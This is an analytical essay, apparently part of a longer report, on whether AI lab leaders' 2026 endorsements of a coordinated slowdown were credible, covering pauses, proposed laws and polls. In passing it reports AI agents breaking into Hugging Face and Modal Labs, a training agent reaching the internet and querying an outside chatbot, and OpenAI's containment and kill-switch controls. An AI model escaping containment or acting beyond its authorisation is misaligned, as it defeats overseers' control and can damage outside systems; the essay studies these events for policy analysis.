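Musk's answer was the shortest. It was also the most surprising, because he had stayed out of the industry's earlier calls for a slowdown. Gibson (2026) reports in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that Musk then repeated his view that AGI is a greater risk to humanity than nuclear weapons. Rivals could learn from this how worried he was, but not what he planned for xAI.

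Altman was the only one of the three to promise action. In the post, quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), he called employee-like access for independent evaluators a great idea and added that "we will do the same". He also wrote that pacing had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI for weeks. *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* (Kanchwala) reports that, in a longer statement, Altman backed independent auditors and shared standards but said that pacing didn't mean stopping.

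Hassabis wrote that the details "need working through, but the direction is correct". His own plan for a standards body also left open when a slowdown would begin.

### Agreement without terms

A leader could have posted any of these answers with almost any plan in mind. One might have meant two more weeks of testing before each release, another a 10% cut in the computing power for research, and a third a six-month stop. All three could sincerely say that they wanted to pace the frontier, and a company that added only the two weeks of testing would have kept its leader's word.

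The four American consumers who filed September's antitrust lawsuit thought the leaders had agreed on much more than a direction. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that their case rests on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need a waiver and Altman's that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. The plaintiffs have to show that the companies reached an agreement, and the posts give no date, amount or duration, which probably helps the defence. A rival lab looking for reassurance would also notice that these details are missing.

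The statements of 12 September made it common knowledge that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had both said they wanted a slower pace, which a private conversation couldn't have done. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. This matters in an assurance game because each lab has to expect the others to slow. When John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the employees' statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) in July, he wrote that it helped to establish "common knowledge" that labs might need ways to coordinate. After 12 September, neither the head of OpenAI nor the head of Anthropic could easily tell employees or Congress that the other would refuse to discuss a slower pace.

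### Was silence an option?

Even leaders unwilling to slow down had good reasons to endorse doing so that Saturday, which weakens the endorsements as evidence of willingness. A few days earlier, the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, had left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Members of Congress were pleading with House Speaker Mike Johnson to keep the House in session to deal with AI, and the midterm elections were about seven weeks away. Berkowitz suggested that putting safety first in public might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown with terms set by others.

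Suppose an observer thought beforehand that there was a 50% chance a particular leader was willing to join a real slowdown. The figures in this example are invented.

| | Willing leaders who would endorse | Unwilling leaders who would endorse | Chance the leader is willing, after an endorsement | Chance the leader is willing, after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary week | 90% | 30% | 75% | 13% |
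| Week of heavy pressure | 95% | 80% | 54% | 20% |

If a leader is under heavy pressure, the endorsement raises the observer's estimate only from 50% to 54%. Silence would still count against the leader, so an unwilling leader has one more reason to speak.

The order of the answers also matters. Musk was joining one other leader, Altman two and Hassabis three. If Hassabis had stayed silent, Google would have been the only one of the four labs by that evening whose leader hadn't agreed. Endorsements can spread this way, like the riot in Granovetter's example, without leading to a slowdown, because a leader needs far fewer others to join before posting a sentence than before giving up months of work.

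But Musk was under less pressure than the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic, the targets of Coxon's accusation, and he had kept quiet in July without obvious harm. His three-word post may therefore be better evidence of a change of mind than its length suggests. It may also have been self-interested. Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race, and the owner of a trailing lab has an obvious reason to agree when the leading lab proposes going slower.

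Altman went further than the pressure required, since he could have agreed with Amodei without promising to let evaluators in. The day before the essay appeared, he had also told Fortune that OpenAI wouldn't go public that year because it had too much safety work to do and would do it better as a private company. That decision can't have been a response to the essay, and it delayed a very large payday. OpenAI may have had other reasons to wait, so the delay doesn't prove that it was willing to slow down, but it was the most expensive step any of the four took that weekend. Karpf complained that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's own listing.

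Altman later said that the shift towards safety would have drawbacks but would be worth it to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). Public confidence is an equally plausible motive for a lab that means to slow down and for one that mainly wants to avoid a harsh law.

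### A slowdown no longer than the lead

Amodei wrote that how much democracies could slow down on their own "will be limited by the lead that U.S. companies have" over authoritarian countries, chiefly China. If they slowed by more than that lead, he argued, Chinese projects would pull ahead and create a serious risk to national security.

Suppose American labs are 12 months away from a dangerous capability at their current speed, and Chinese labs are L months behind them. The American labs can then take up to 12 + L months to reach it without Chinese labs overtaking them.

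| Lead (L) | Longest delay | American labs arrive after | Average speed, compared with now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 15 months | 80% |
| 6 months | 6 months | 18 months | 67% |
| 12 months | 12 months | 24 months | 50% |

Amodei hoped for an extra year or two. With a six-month lead, the first two steps of his plan could provide at most six months, and the rest would have to come from slowing China, by agreement or by other means. He also wrote that a coordinated strategy could gain time without sacrificing America's lead. That is true only if China slows down too, because a slowdown among democracies uses up their lead, and a lab that takes the full delay has none left.

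The ceiling makes sense even for someone who doesn't care which country wins. If Chinese labs will reach the dangerous capability in 18 months whatever happens in America, an American delay of more than six months would let them get there first without postponing the danger any further.

That argument assumes that China's speed doesn't depend on America's. Amodei's own company, Anthropic, has accused Chinese labs of training their models on Claude's answers, and labs that copy the leader will slow down when the leader does. If American labs with a six-month lead drop to half speed while Chinese labs continue at full speed, the Chinese labs catch up in 12 months, and the Americans have gained six months of delay. If the Chinese labs instead slow to 75% of their old speed because they have less to copy, they need 24 months to catch up, and the delay doubles to 12 months. The maximum delay may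 therefore be longer than the lead.

Labs also have to agree on how long the lead is. Suppose the true lead is six months, and each of four labs independently estimates it at three, six or nine months with equal probability. Each lab will slow down only for as long as its own estimate. If none will slow down without the others, the slowdown lasts only as long as the lowest estimate. The chance that at least one lab estimates three months is 1 − (2/3)⁴, or about 80%, and in that case the slowdown ends with half of the available time unused.

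Averaging the four estimates would help a good deal. In the same example, the average falls between 4.5 and 7.5 months 88% of the time. The labs could agree in advance to accept an average, or an outside body's figure, though too high a figure would let China overtake them.

It isn't clear how they would measure the lead. Bauschard asks which capabilities a country has to lead on, by how much and for how long. Judged by the performance of released models, Kimi K3 had arguably brought the US lead close to zero, but Parrack's measures of research and computing power still put the United States ahead. A promise to slow by as much as the lead allows is therefore as loose as the EU's offer to match comparable efforts, because a lab that doesn't want to slow can judge by released models and say it has no lead to give up.

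Other critics thought a slowdown of this length would be too short. Responding to Amodei's second essay, in November, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argued on behalf of the AI Futures Project that getting the risk very low would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. If so, the most important of Amodei's steps is the third, which the labs can do least about.

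### Sacks, Trump and Sanders

Late that night David Sacks, who had been the White House's AI and crypto czar until March and still chaired the president's council of science advisers, told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down. He wrote that they were the frontier, and that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". He rejected everything they had asked for in return. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he accused them of wanting to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", opposed an approval process for models, and questioned METR's independence. He added that if the companies didn't pace themselves voluntarily, everyone would know that the essay had been a bid for regulatory capture or "an election-season psyop".

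Sacks was proposing a test of sincerity, but a sincere lab that doubted its rivals enough could fail it. He was also telling two competitors to make an agreement while refusing the waiver that would have protected the agreement. The four consumers filed their case within about a week.

His challenge was fairer for smaller steps. A lab can delay its own model without a waiver, and each of the two companies had just heard the other say it wanted a slower pace. Altman seems to have accepted part of the point when he said OpenAI wouldn't wait for a waiver. If either company took no step of its own in the following months, an observer could reasonably hold that against it.

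Sacks thought that product liability and market pressure already disciplined the labs. Liability may deter a company from causing damage it could afford to pay for, but it is a much weaker deterrent against a catastrophe that would cost more than the company is worth. That is the kind of disaster that puts labs in an assurance game.

President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns about AI, and within days he called the fears a hoax. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reported on 16 September that Sacks agreed with Trump and had suggested that Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated". Supporters of Trump's position mostly cited China. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) praised Trump's instincts and attacked Amodei's plan.

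Trump's reaction made it less likely that the four leaders would have to act on their endorsements, because Amodei's second step needed the government to permit some kinds of coordination and his third needed it to negotiate. Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, called the slowdown abortive by design. That is too strong for the first step, which Anthropic and OpenAI could carry out without anyone's permission.

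Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing for a law that would force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal. Such a law would bind all four labs, but it went much further than Amodei wanted, since he wanted training to continue. A leader who feared a ban would have found voluntary pacing attractive whether or not he wanted to slow down, which is another reason not to read too much into the endorsements.

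### What rivals could now expect

Anthropic and OpenAI had both promised access to evaluators, and everyone would be able to see if the evaluators did not arrive or did not get that access. This made the two labs easier to trust on openness. It also made them somewhat easier to trust on pace, since a company that secretly planned to race would not be eager to have inspectors on site.

Google's position changed least, because Hassabis had already said about as much in January and no longer ran the lab. Musk controls his lab, so his statement mattered more, even though he had promised nothing.

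Suppose, as a rough illustration, that before 12 September Anthropic gave OpenAI and Google a 60% chance each of joining a slowdown and xAI 10%, and that the three would decide independently. The chance that all of them would join was then 3.6%. If the day's endorsements raised OpenAI to 70% and xAI to 30%, the combined chance would rise to 12.6%. Most of the increase comes from Musk's xAI, because its low probability had reduced the combined chance the most. But 12.6% is still far below the two-thirds that a lab needs in the first payoff table.

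If Anthropic needed only OpenAI to join, that day's endorsements would have moved it from 60% to 70%, just enough. Whether the endorsements could start a slowdown therefore depended heavily on how many rivals each lab was waiting for, and none of the four posts included a number.

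## What the companies did: pauses, delays and releases

None of the four leaders who endorsed a slowdown on 12 September 2026 gave a figure for it. Over the next eleven weeks, OpenAI and Anthropic took some steps that they quantified, while the labs kept improving their models. The table lists the main moves in both directions, starting with OpenAI's first pause in the summer.

| Date in 2026 | Company | Step |
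|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Discloses a two-week halt to some training and puts its largest planned run on hold |
| By 11 September | OpenAI | Launches GPT-6 Astra |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Stops training and evaluating its most capable models |
| 28 September | OpenAI | Holds back GPT-6.1 Astra |
| October | Anthropic | Agrees to let METR assess its models and safety practices |
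| 5 November | OpenAI | Announces GPT-6 Cyber |
| November | Anthropic | Sells shares to the public for the first time |
| November | xAI | Musk forecasts that Grok 5 will overtake a rival's model |
| 29 November | Google DeepMind | Credits self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Announces a training delay, a 14-day waiting period and a pause in frontier releases |

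### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI's first pause followed the July incident in which its models broke into Hugging Face. On 18 August it disclosed that it had stopped reinforcement learning on its next model for two weeks (Nihon Jiji Shimbun, *OpenAI Sets Out Three Stages of Safeguards for AI in Development*, 2026). It had also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it strengthened its safeguards (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls*, 2026). OpenAI's reasons were the break-in and Astra's possible hacking abilities, which it also gave for rewriting its safety rules, and neither concerned its rivals.

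Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that by September Altman had talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with other labs. OpenAI had just launched GPT-6 Astra, and demand was so high that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro tier. A lab short of chips may lose less by pausing, because it can move some computing power from training to serving paying customers.

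The second pause began on 20 September, after an AI agent in training gained limited access to the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, a person began investigating three minutes later, and the company stopped the job after two and a half hours. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quoted the company's promise to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards".

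That condition concerned OpenAI's own safeguards, so nothing Google or Anthropic did could have shortened or extended the pause. Rivals could learn from the pause that OpenAI would stop when it found a fault, but they learned much less about whether OpenAI would stay stopped once it had fixed the fault and a competitor was catching up. They would need to know that before joining a coordinated slowdown.

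OpenAI lost eleven days of work on its best models because of the pause. It also decided not to restart the training run in which the agent had misbehaved, according to Beijing Business Today's *OpenAI Again Pauses Frontier Model Training* (2026), so it probably wasted some of the computing power it had already used. ChatGPT kept running throughout.

On 28 September OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that against the risk that it would act without authorisation. OpenAI announced the delay a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when it was useful for the company to look careful. The delay didn't stop the series for long. By early December OpenAI's strongest public model was GPT-6.2 Astra.

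Outsiders could check parts of this. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published their own reports on the July incident. To confirm a pause, outsiders would also have needed access to OpenAI's training runs. OpenAI did not announce the September pause until 25 September, five days after it began, which left rivals little time to join.

### OpenAI's account of its controls

OpenAI described its new safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November. A model now goes through three stages: research, use by OpenAI's staff, and release. It has to pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, and OpenAI can stop training or withhold a release if there isn't enough evidence that the model is safe.

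OpenAI applies its strictest containment during research because it doesn't think it can yet rely on a model's alignment alone to prevent harm. It trains frontier models without internet access and uses teams of its own strongest models to look for ways out. A central system called Control Room can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. That is faster than the two and a half hours in September, although that figure also includes the time people took to investigate and decide.

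These controls slow OpenAI down only when a review fails or an alarm goes off. They could still help with a coordinated slowdown, because a company that can track and stop all its frontier research from one place could also show an inspector that it had stopped. This would reassure rivals only if OpenAI let outsiders see the system's records.

### Anthropic delays without an incident

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next generation of models from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He said no safety incident had prompted the decision, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on security and alignment by January.

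Anthropic's delay is better evidence of willingness to slow down than either of OpenAI's pauses. OpenAI stopped after something had gone wrong, when carrying on would have been hard to defend. Anthropic could have started training in November without having to explain itself. It also waited while OpenAI was training again, so it wasn't relying on its main rival to slow down too. Unlike the slowdown Amodei had discussed at Davos, the delay didn't require an agreement with China or a ban on chip sales.

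Anthropic had other reasons to look cautious that month. On the day its shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). A few days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wrote that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances compel its decisions in ways that aren't obvious.

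Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. But Lifland estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, or slightly more, probably because Anthropic's research continued in the meantime, so the model it trains in January can be better than the one it would have trained in November. Both could be right, since a company can lose six weeks of sales from a new product while falling only slightly behind in research.

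Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares had dipped below their initial price of $83 the week before, and rose by 7% or 8% on the morning of the announcement. Many things can move a share price in a day, but the delay had no visible cost to shareholders, so a company that only wanted to look careful might have done the same.

Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees from building models to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others, including some of its most senior people. This may be a bigger sacrifice than pausing a training run, because a company can restart a run within days but would take longer to reverse a reorganisation of that size.

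Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better classifiers, the programs that detect attempts to misuse the models. This reduces the danger from criminals, but it could make a coordinated slowdown harder. A long pause extends the lag in which a lab can race in secret, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, so rivals know less about how far ahead Anthropic is. Anthropic needs outside evaluators to make up for this.

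### Fourteen days

Anthropic's other new step was a 14-day waiting period after training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it won't use the model for research to make later models more capable, but it can still use it for safety and security work. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) noted that Amodei described the company's voluntary steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

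A 14-day waiting period delays research by less than 14 days, because the lab can keep working with its previous model. Suppose each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast. During the wait, the lab does 14 days of work at the old speed, which would have taken 9.3 days with the new model, so it loses 4.7 days. In general, a wait of w days delays research by w × (1 − 1/s) days if the new model makes research s times as fast.

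| Waiting period | Delay per model, if s = 1.5 | Delay over six models |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 4.7 days | 4 weeks |
| 60 days | 20 days | 4 months |
| 90 days | 30 days | 6 months |

Lifland's more detailed modelling gives similar results. If Anthropic kept to the 14-day wait throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks, and AI that could do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are median estimates with wide uncertainty, and those for the longer wait rest on the generous assumption that it applies to every small improvement in a model.

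By these estimates, the 14-day wait would matter more than the six-week delay because it applies to each new frontier model rather than to a single training run. It also becomes more valuable as models contribute more to research. METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

The mathematician Olle Häggström thought the offer was hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he compared the race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He had earlier complained that Amodei wanted to slow to 50 when he needed to stop the car, and he now thought the offer was closer to slowing to 85. Even the AI Futures Project's own example of such a limit, a nine-month lag, is almost 20 times as long as Anthropic's.

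Outsiders would also find it hard to check whether Anthropic was waiting. Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier, and some research makes a model both safer and more useful. An evaluator working inside the company could ask what each project was for, but would sometimes have to take the researchers' word for it.

### What Amodei wants the law to require

Amodei announced these steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which is mainly a proposal for legislation. He wanted a law for companies at or near the frontier, based on five principles:

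- Companies would assess the risks each time they started training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
- Every frontier company would have to admit outside evaluators, as Anthropic had promised to do in September.
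- A company would have to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. An expert agency could lengthen the wait.
- The agency would stop companies from training or deploying models above certain levels of capability until their safety and security had kept up.

This was much tougher than the law he had proposed in June, which centred on blocking releases. Parekh said the second and fifth principles together were close to a licence to train. Amodei still opposed a general pause.

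In September Amodei had also considered limiting the computing power companies use for research. He now preferred limits based on capability, because they reward companies for making their models safer. Lifland disagreed and favoured caps on computing power, but accepted that the government should be able to block dangerous models.

Caps would reassure rivals more, because an inspector can measure computing power more easily than safety. Under Amodei's rule, a rival that convinced the agency its model was safe could continue at full speed. This would be a good result if the agency was right, but researchers still can't assess these risks reliably, so labs would dispute its decisions.

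Lifland also thought labs should pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States was serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, labs should resume research as slowly as they could without losing to China. Like Gorbachev's troop cuts, the pause would show seriousness through a sacrifice. Amodei instead wanted to keep developing AI at a slower pace while governments negotiated.

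*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". Like Anthropic's call in June, they had little chance of success, which makes them weak evidence of sincerity.

Still, some of its terms are hard to explain as regulatory capture. Amodei wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he didn't want compliance with the federal law to protect companies from lawsuits. A company trying to use regulation for its own benefit would probably ask for the opposite on both points. The principle on capability suits Anthropic better, because a company with a large safety staff could more easily satisfy the agency than a smaller challenger could.

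### The race continued

OpenAI published an essay on the same day as Amodei's. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, and developers would raise those limits as safeguards improved. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, OpenAI and Anthropic had both acknowledged that slowing down would hurt them competitively.

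In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI had written that pacing would require both collective action by the labs and government intervention, and had promised to share concrete policy proposals "soon". But as Parekh pointed out, the November essay named no role for government, no waiting period and no means of enforcement. Rivals could learn from the essay which direction OpenAI favoured, but not when OpenAI would slow down.

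OpenAI had also kept developing new products, which shows that a company can pause for safety and still advance quickly over the year. It announced GPT-6 Cyber, a model for cybersecurity, five weeks after its second pause ended. Its November account of its safeguards described, as one example, a research project in which 10,000 AI agents worked together to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids flow.

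Google DeepMind and xAI gave rivals less reason to expect a slowdown. On 29 November, Google DeepMind attributed Gemini's large gains to self-improvement. The next day, Amodei asked Congress to limit the speed of the same process. After Musk's forecast about Grok 5, other labs could expect xAI to move faster in the coming months, though the forecast doesn't prove that he would refuse to join a pause.

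Anthropic's record-breaking flotation also added to the pressure, because the company now has public shareholders who will expect it to keep up with competitors. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) described the gap between the 14 days Anthropic adopted and the 60 to 90 days it recommended as a sign of the pressure on labs to balance safety against investors' demands for new models.

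### Did one lab's restraint encourage another's?

If the labs are in an assurance game, a step by one of them should make the others readier to follow.

| Step | What prompted it | Cost | Outside check | Response from rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first pause | The July break-in and Astra's abilities | Two weeks of some training, and a delay to its largest run | Reports on the break-in, though not on the pause | No clear response |
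| OpenAI's second pause | Another incident | Eleven days and an abandoned run | Mainly OpenAI's own account | Possibly Anthropic's delay |
| Anthropic's evaluators | General concern about safety, and a wish to set an example | Some privacy | The evaluators themselves | Altman promised the same |
| Anthropic's training delay | No incident | Six weeks for one model, but perhaps only days of progress | Possible for evaluators | OpenAI's essay the same day, without a delay |
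| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Amodei's proposal for a law | Perhaps two to four weeks in total | Difficult even for evaluators | No waiting period in OpenAI's essay |

The use of outside evaluators is the clearest case of one lab following another. Altman promised within hours to match Anthropic, and Amodei reported in November that Anthropic had begun working with outside evaluators. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI chief executives signed, also encouraged similar steps across the industry. But this step was the easiest to copy because it did the least to slow anyone down.

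The evidence that labs influence each other is much weaker for pauses and delays. Anthropic's delay came after OpenAI's second pause, and seeing a rival stop may have made it easier for Amodei to do the same. But Amodei didn't give this as a reason, and OpenAI was training again by then. The other labs had only a few days to respond to Anthropic's announcement before early December, so it is too early to say it didn't influence them.

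These steps show that a lab's participation threshold depends on how much it has to give up. Anthropic was willing to delay a training run by six weeks and wait 14 days with no partners, but it wanted a law binding its competitors before it would wait 60 to 90 days. A sincere lab in an assurance game would behave this way, but a lab that wanted credit for restraint while giving up as little as possible would behave much the same.

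Anthropic could have made a conditional commitment by promising to wait 60 days as soon as OpenAI and Google DeepMind did too, with the evaluators confirming that all three had complied. Each rival would then have known exactly what it could gain by waiting. Competition law may have discouraged such a precise offer. Amodei said only that Anthropic might lengthen its wait over time, which gave the other labs no reason to believe that Anthropic would do so if they waited too.

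## Help for a pause or an excuse for racing: the cases compared

The table compares the leaders' main statements and actions. It starts a month before Davos, when Musk said he would "certainly slow down AI and robotics" if he could.

| Speaker | Statement or step | Condition | Addressed to | Trigger or check | Cost to the speaker | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, December 2025 | Would slow AI down | "If he could" | The public | None | Almost none | Preference remark |
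| Hassabis, January 2026 | Would advocate a pause | The whole world agrees | A journalist | None | Almost none | Conditional willingness |
| Amodei, January | Wished for a slower timeline | A deal China must keep, or no chips for China | A conference audience | Enforcement, without details | Almost none | Preference remark |
| Amodei, February | Open to slowing down with China | China slows too | A newspaper | Verification, without details | Almost none | Conditional willingness |
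| Anthropic, June | "Expects" to slow or pause | Other frontier developers do too | Governments, researchers and labs | Verification that nobody has built yet | Some research | Conditional willingness |
| Anthropic's policy, July | Will delay in two situations | A clear lead, or careful competitors | The public | Anthropic judges | Embarrassment if it fails | Between conditional willingness and commitment |
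| Hassabis, July | A standards body that could coordinate a slowdown | The body thinks it necessary | The US government | Model tests, but no trigger for slowing | Months of lobbying | Preference remark, with work behind it |
| Altman, late July | "May have to pace" AI | None about rivals | The White House, Congress and a podcast audience | None | Almost none | Preference remark |
| Amodei, 12 September | Labs must slow down | Other labs and governments take part | Labs and governments | Outside evaluators | Some privacy | Unilateral on openness, conditional on pace |
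| Musk, Altman and Hassabis, 12 September | Agreed with Amodei | None stated | The public | Evaluators, from Altman only | Some privacy for OpenAI | Preference remarks |
| OpenAI, 20 September | Stopped its most capable training | Its own safeguards | The public | Mainly its own account | Eleven days and an abandoned run | Unilateral step |
| Anthropic, 30 November | Six-week delay and 14-day waits | None | Congress and the public | Evaluators, in part | Perhaps weeks of progress | Unilateral step |

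None of the leaders in the table made a full commitment to slow down if their rivals did. They went from loose offers to small steps of their own. Competition law explains some of this, but not why Hassabis and Altman never said what their own labs would do if others slowed.

The speakers also mostly addressed people who couldn't meet their conditions. Only Anthropic in June and Amodei in September asked other labs for anything.

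Musk's first remark is the oddest, since he already controlled a lab and could have slowed it. He presumably meant the whole field. But he had signed the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause, then announced xAI that July.

### What legislators took from the remarks

The best evidence that the remarks helped the case for a pause is Senator Bernie Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which he announced in March with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. The bill's findings say that the heads of the major AI companies have called for "reasonable pauses". They cite Hassabis's remark that he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies had also paused, and Amodei's that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. Sanders's office repeated both remarks to the press, with their conditions, in *Sanders,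 Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

The bill drops the conditions and would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres in the United States until Congress had passed laws on safety, jobs and the environment, whatever other countries did. It would also ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws. The bill cites Hassabis in support of this policy, although he had already said that a pause by one nation would be no use.

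Sanders had already called for a moratorium on data centres in December 2025, so he didn't need persuading, but the remarks made his case more credible. It is no surprise that a senator who has long attacked big technology companies wants to halt their construction projects. The idea of a pause is harder to dismiss as ignorant when the head of Google DeepMind has said yes to one.

By August, Sanders was quoting the companies' written policies instead. In a letter to Altman, Amodei and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, Sanders (2026) told them to "stand by your words" and pause. He cited Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause if its safety procedures fell behind, and 2025 promises from Meta and OpenAI to stop development at a critical level of danger. He left out the leaders' remarks about slowing down if others did. His office used the same three promises on 3 September in *Sanders, Casar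 to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, which described the coming bill as holding the labs "to their words".

That choice makes sense. A company can break a promise about its own models by itself, but nobody can break "I would stop if the others did" until the others stop. The remarks can show that a pause is respectable, but they are nearly useless for accusing a company of bad faith. (Anthropic had replaced its 2023 promise in February, which the letter doesn't mention.)

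Opponents of a pause could also use the leaders' conditions to argue against it. In *Bernie Sanders just told three AI CEOs to stop building* (2026), Stanciuc noted that the lab employees' July statement weakened Sanders's case, because it said that no single lab could risk slowing down alone. On the day Sanders announced his ban, ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, made the same argument about countries, saying the ban would give China an advantage without eliminating the risks. SFist (2026), a local news site previewing the Stop the AI Race march in March, observed that the campaign's demand would require every Chinese company to pause, "and that seems impossible".

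People who wanted a pause quoted the lab leaders' stated willingness to slow down, while those who didn't quoted the condition, in the same sentence, that rivals slow down too.

The September endorsements had a quicker effect on the argument in Congress. *'Hit the Brakes'* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that within hours of Amodei's essay, lawmakers were treating it as a sign that they had to act and were asking for more than he had, including liability laws and a ban on superintelligence. Sanders had announced his bill nine days before the endorsements, so they can't have caused it. He unveiled it on 23 September, as technology executives were urging the United Nations to act, according to Barrett's *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026).

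Likely Democratic presidential candidates were more cautious. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) described them avoiding the subject in August, seven months after Davos. Midterm candidates in both parties were quicker to support a pause in building data centres, but they were responding to voters. In a Fox News poll, 70% of voters opposed having a data centre in their community, and those who worry about their electricity bills have a reason to object whatever Hassabis says about slowing down.

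Pause organisations plainly value such remarks. More than 300 people marched through London on 28 February to demand that chief executives publicly support a pause, which PauseAI (2026) called the first step towards binding international regulation. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* argues that the belief that a pause is impossible is self-fulfilling because it stops people from trying, a reason that fits the assurance game.

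### Polls before and after September

Americans wanted AI to slow down long before any of these remarks. The earliest polls in the table, by YouGov and the research group Rethink Priorities, followed the 2023 pause letter. Later polls came from Gallup and the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports the most recent figures, from a poll by the AP-NORC research centre. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) gives that poll's answer options.

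| Poll of Americans | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | Support for a six-month pause on some AI development, after mentioning the letter | 69% in favour |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | Support for a pause, after also mentioning the letter's opponents | 51% in favour, 25% against |
| AI Policy Institute, July 2023 | Whether to slow AI down or speed it up | 72% slow down, 8% speed up |
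| Gallup, spring 2025 | Whether to keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly | 80% keep the rules, 9% put speed first |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September 2026 | Whether AI is developing too fast, too slowly or about right | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly, 27% about right |

These polls can't establish a trend because each pollster asked a different question. Mentioning opponents seems to have lowered support for the 2023 pause by 18 points within a month, more than most events would be likely to move opinion. Even if AP-NORC had asked its question in August, support would have had to rise by about 4 points for the change to exceed sampling error, since each poll of that size has a margin of error of 2.9 points.

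The polls rule out the idea that the leaders created the demand. At most, the leaders made it easier to act on. The AP-NORC poll found that majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) thought AI was moving too fast, less than two weeks after President Trump had called the fears a hoax. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published six days after the endorsements, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, which is closer to Amodei's proposal than to Sanders's.

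### The incidents are the main rival explanation

Pressure for a slowdown also grew between Davos and September. Axios traces it to a series of disclosures that began in April, when Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model called Claude Mythos had found security flaws that people had missed for nearly two decades. In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and a second company, Modal Labs.

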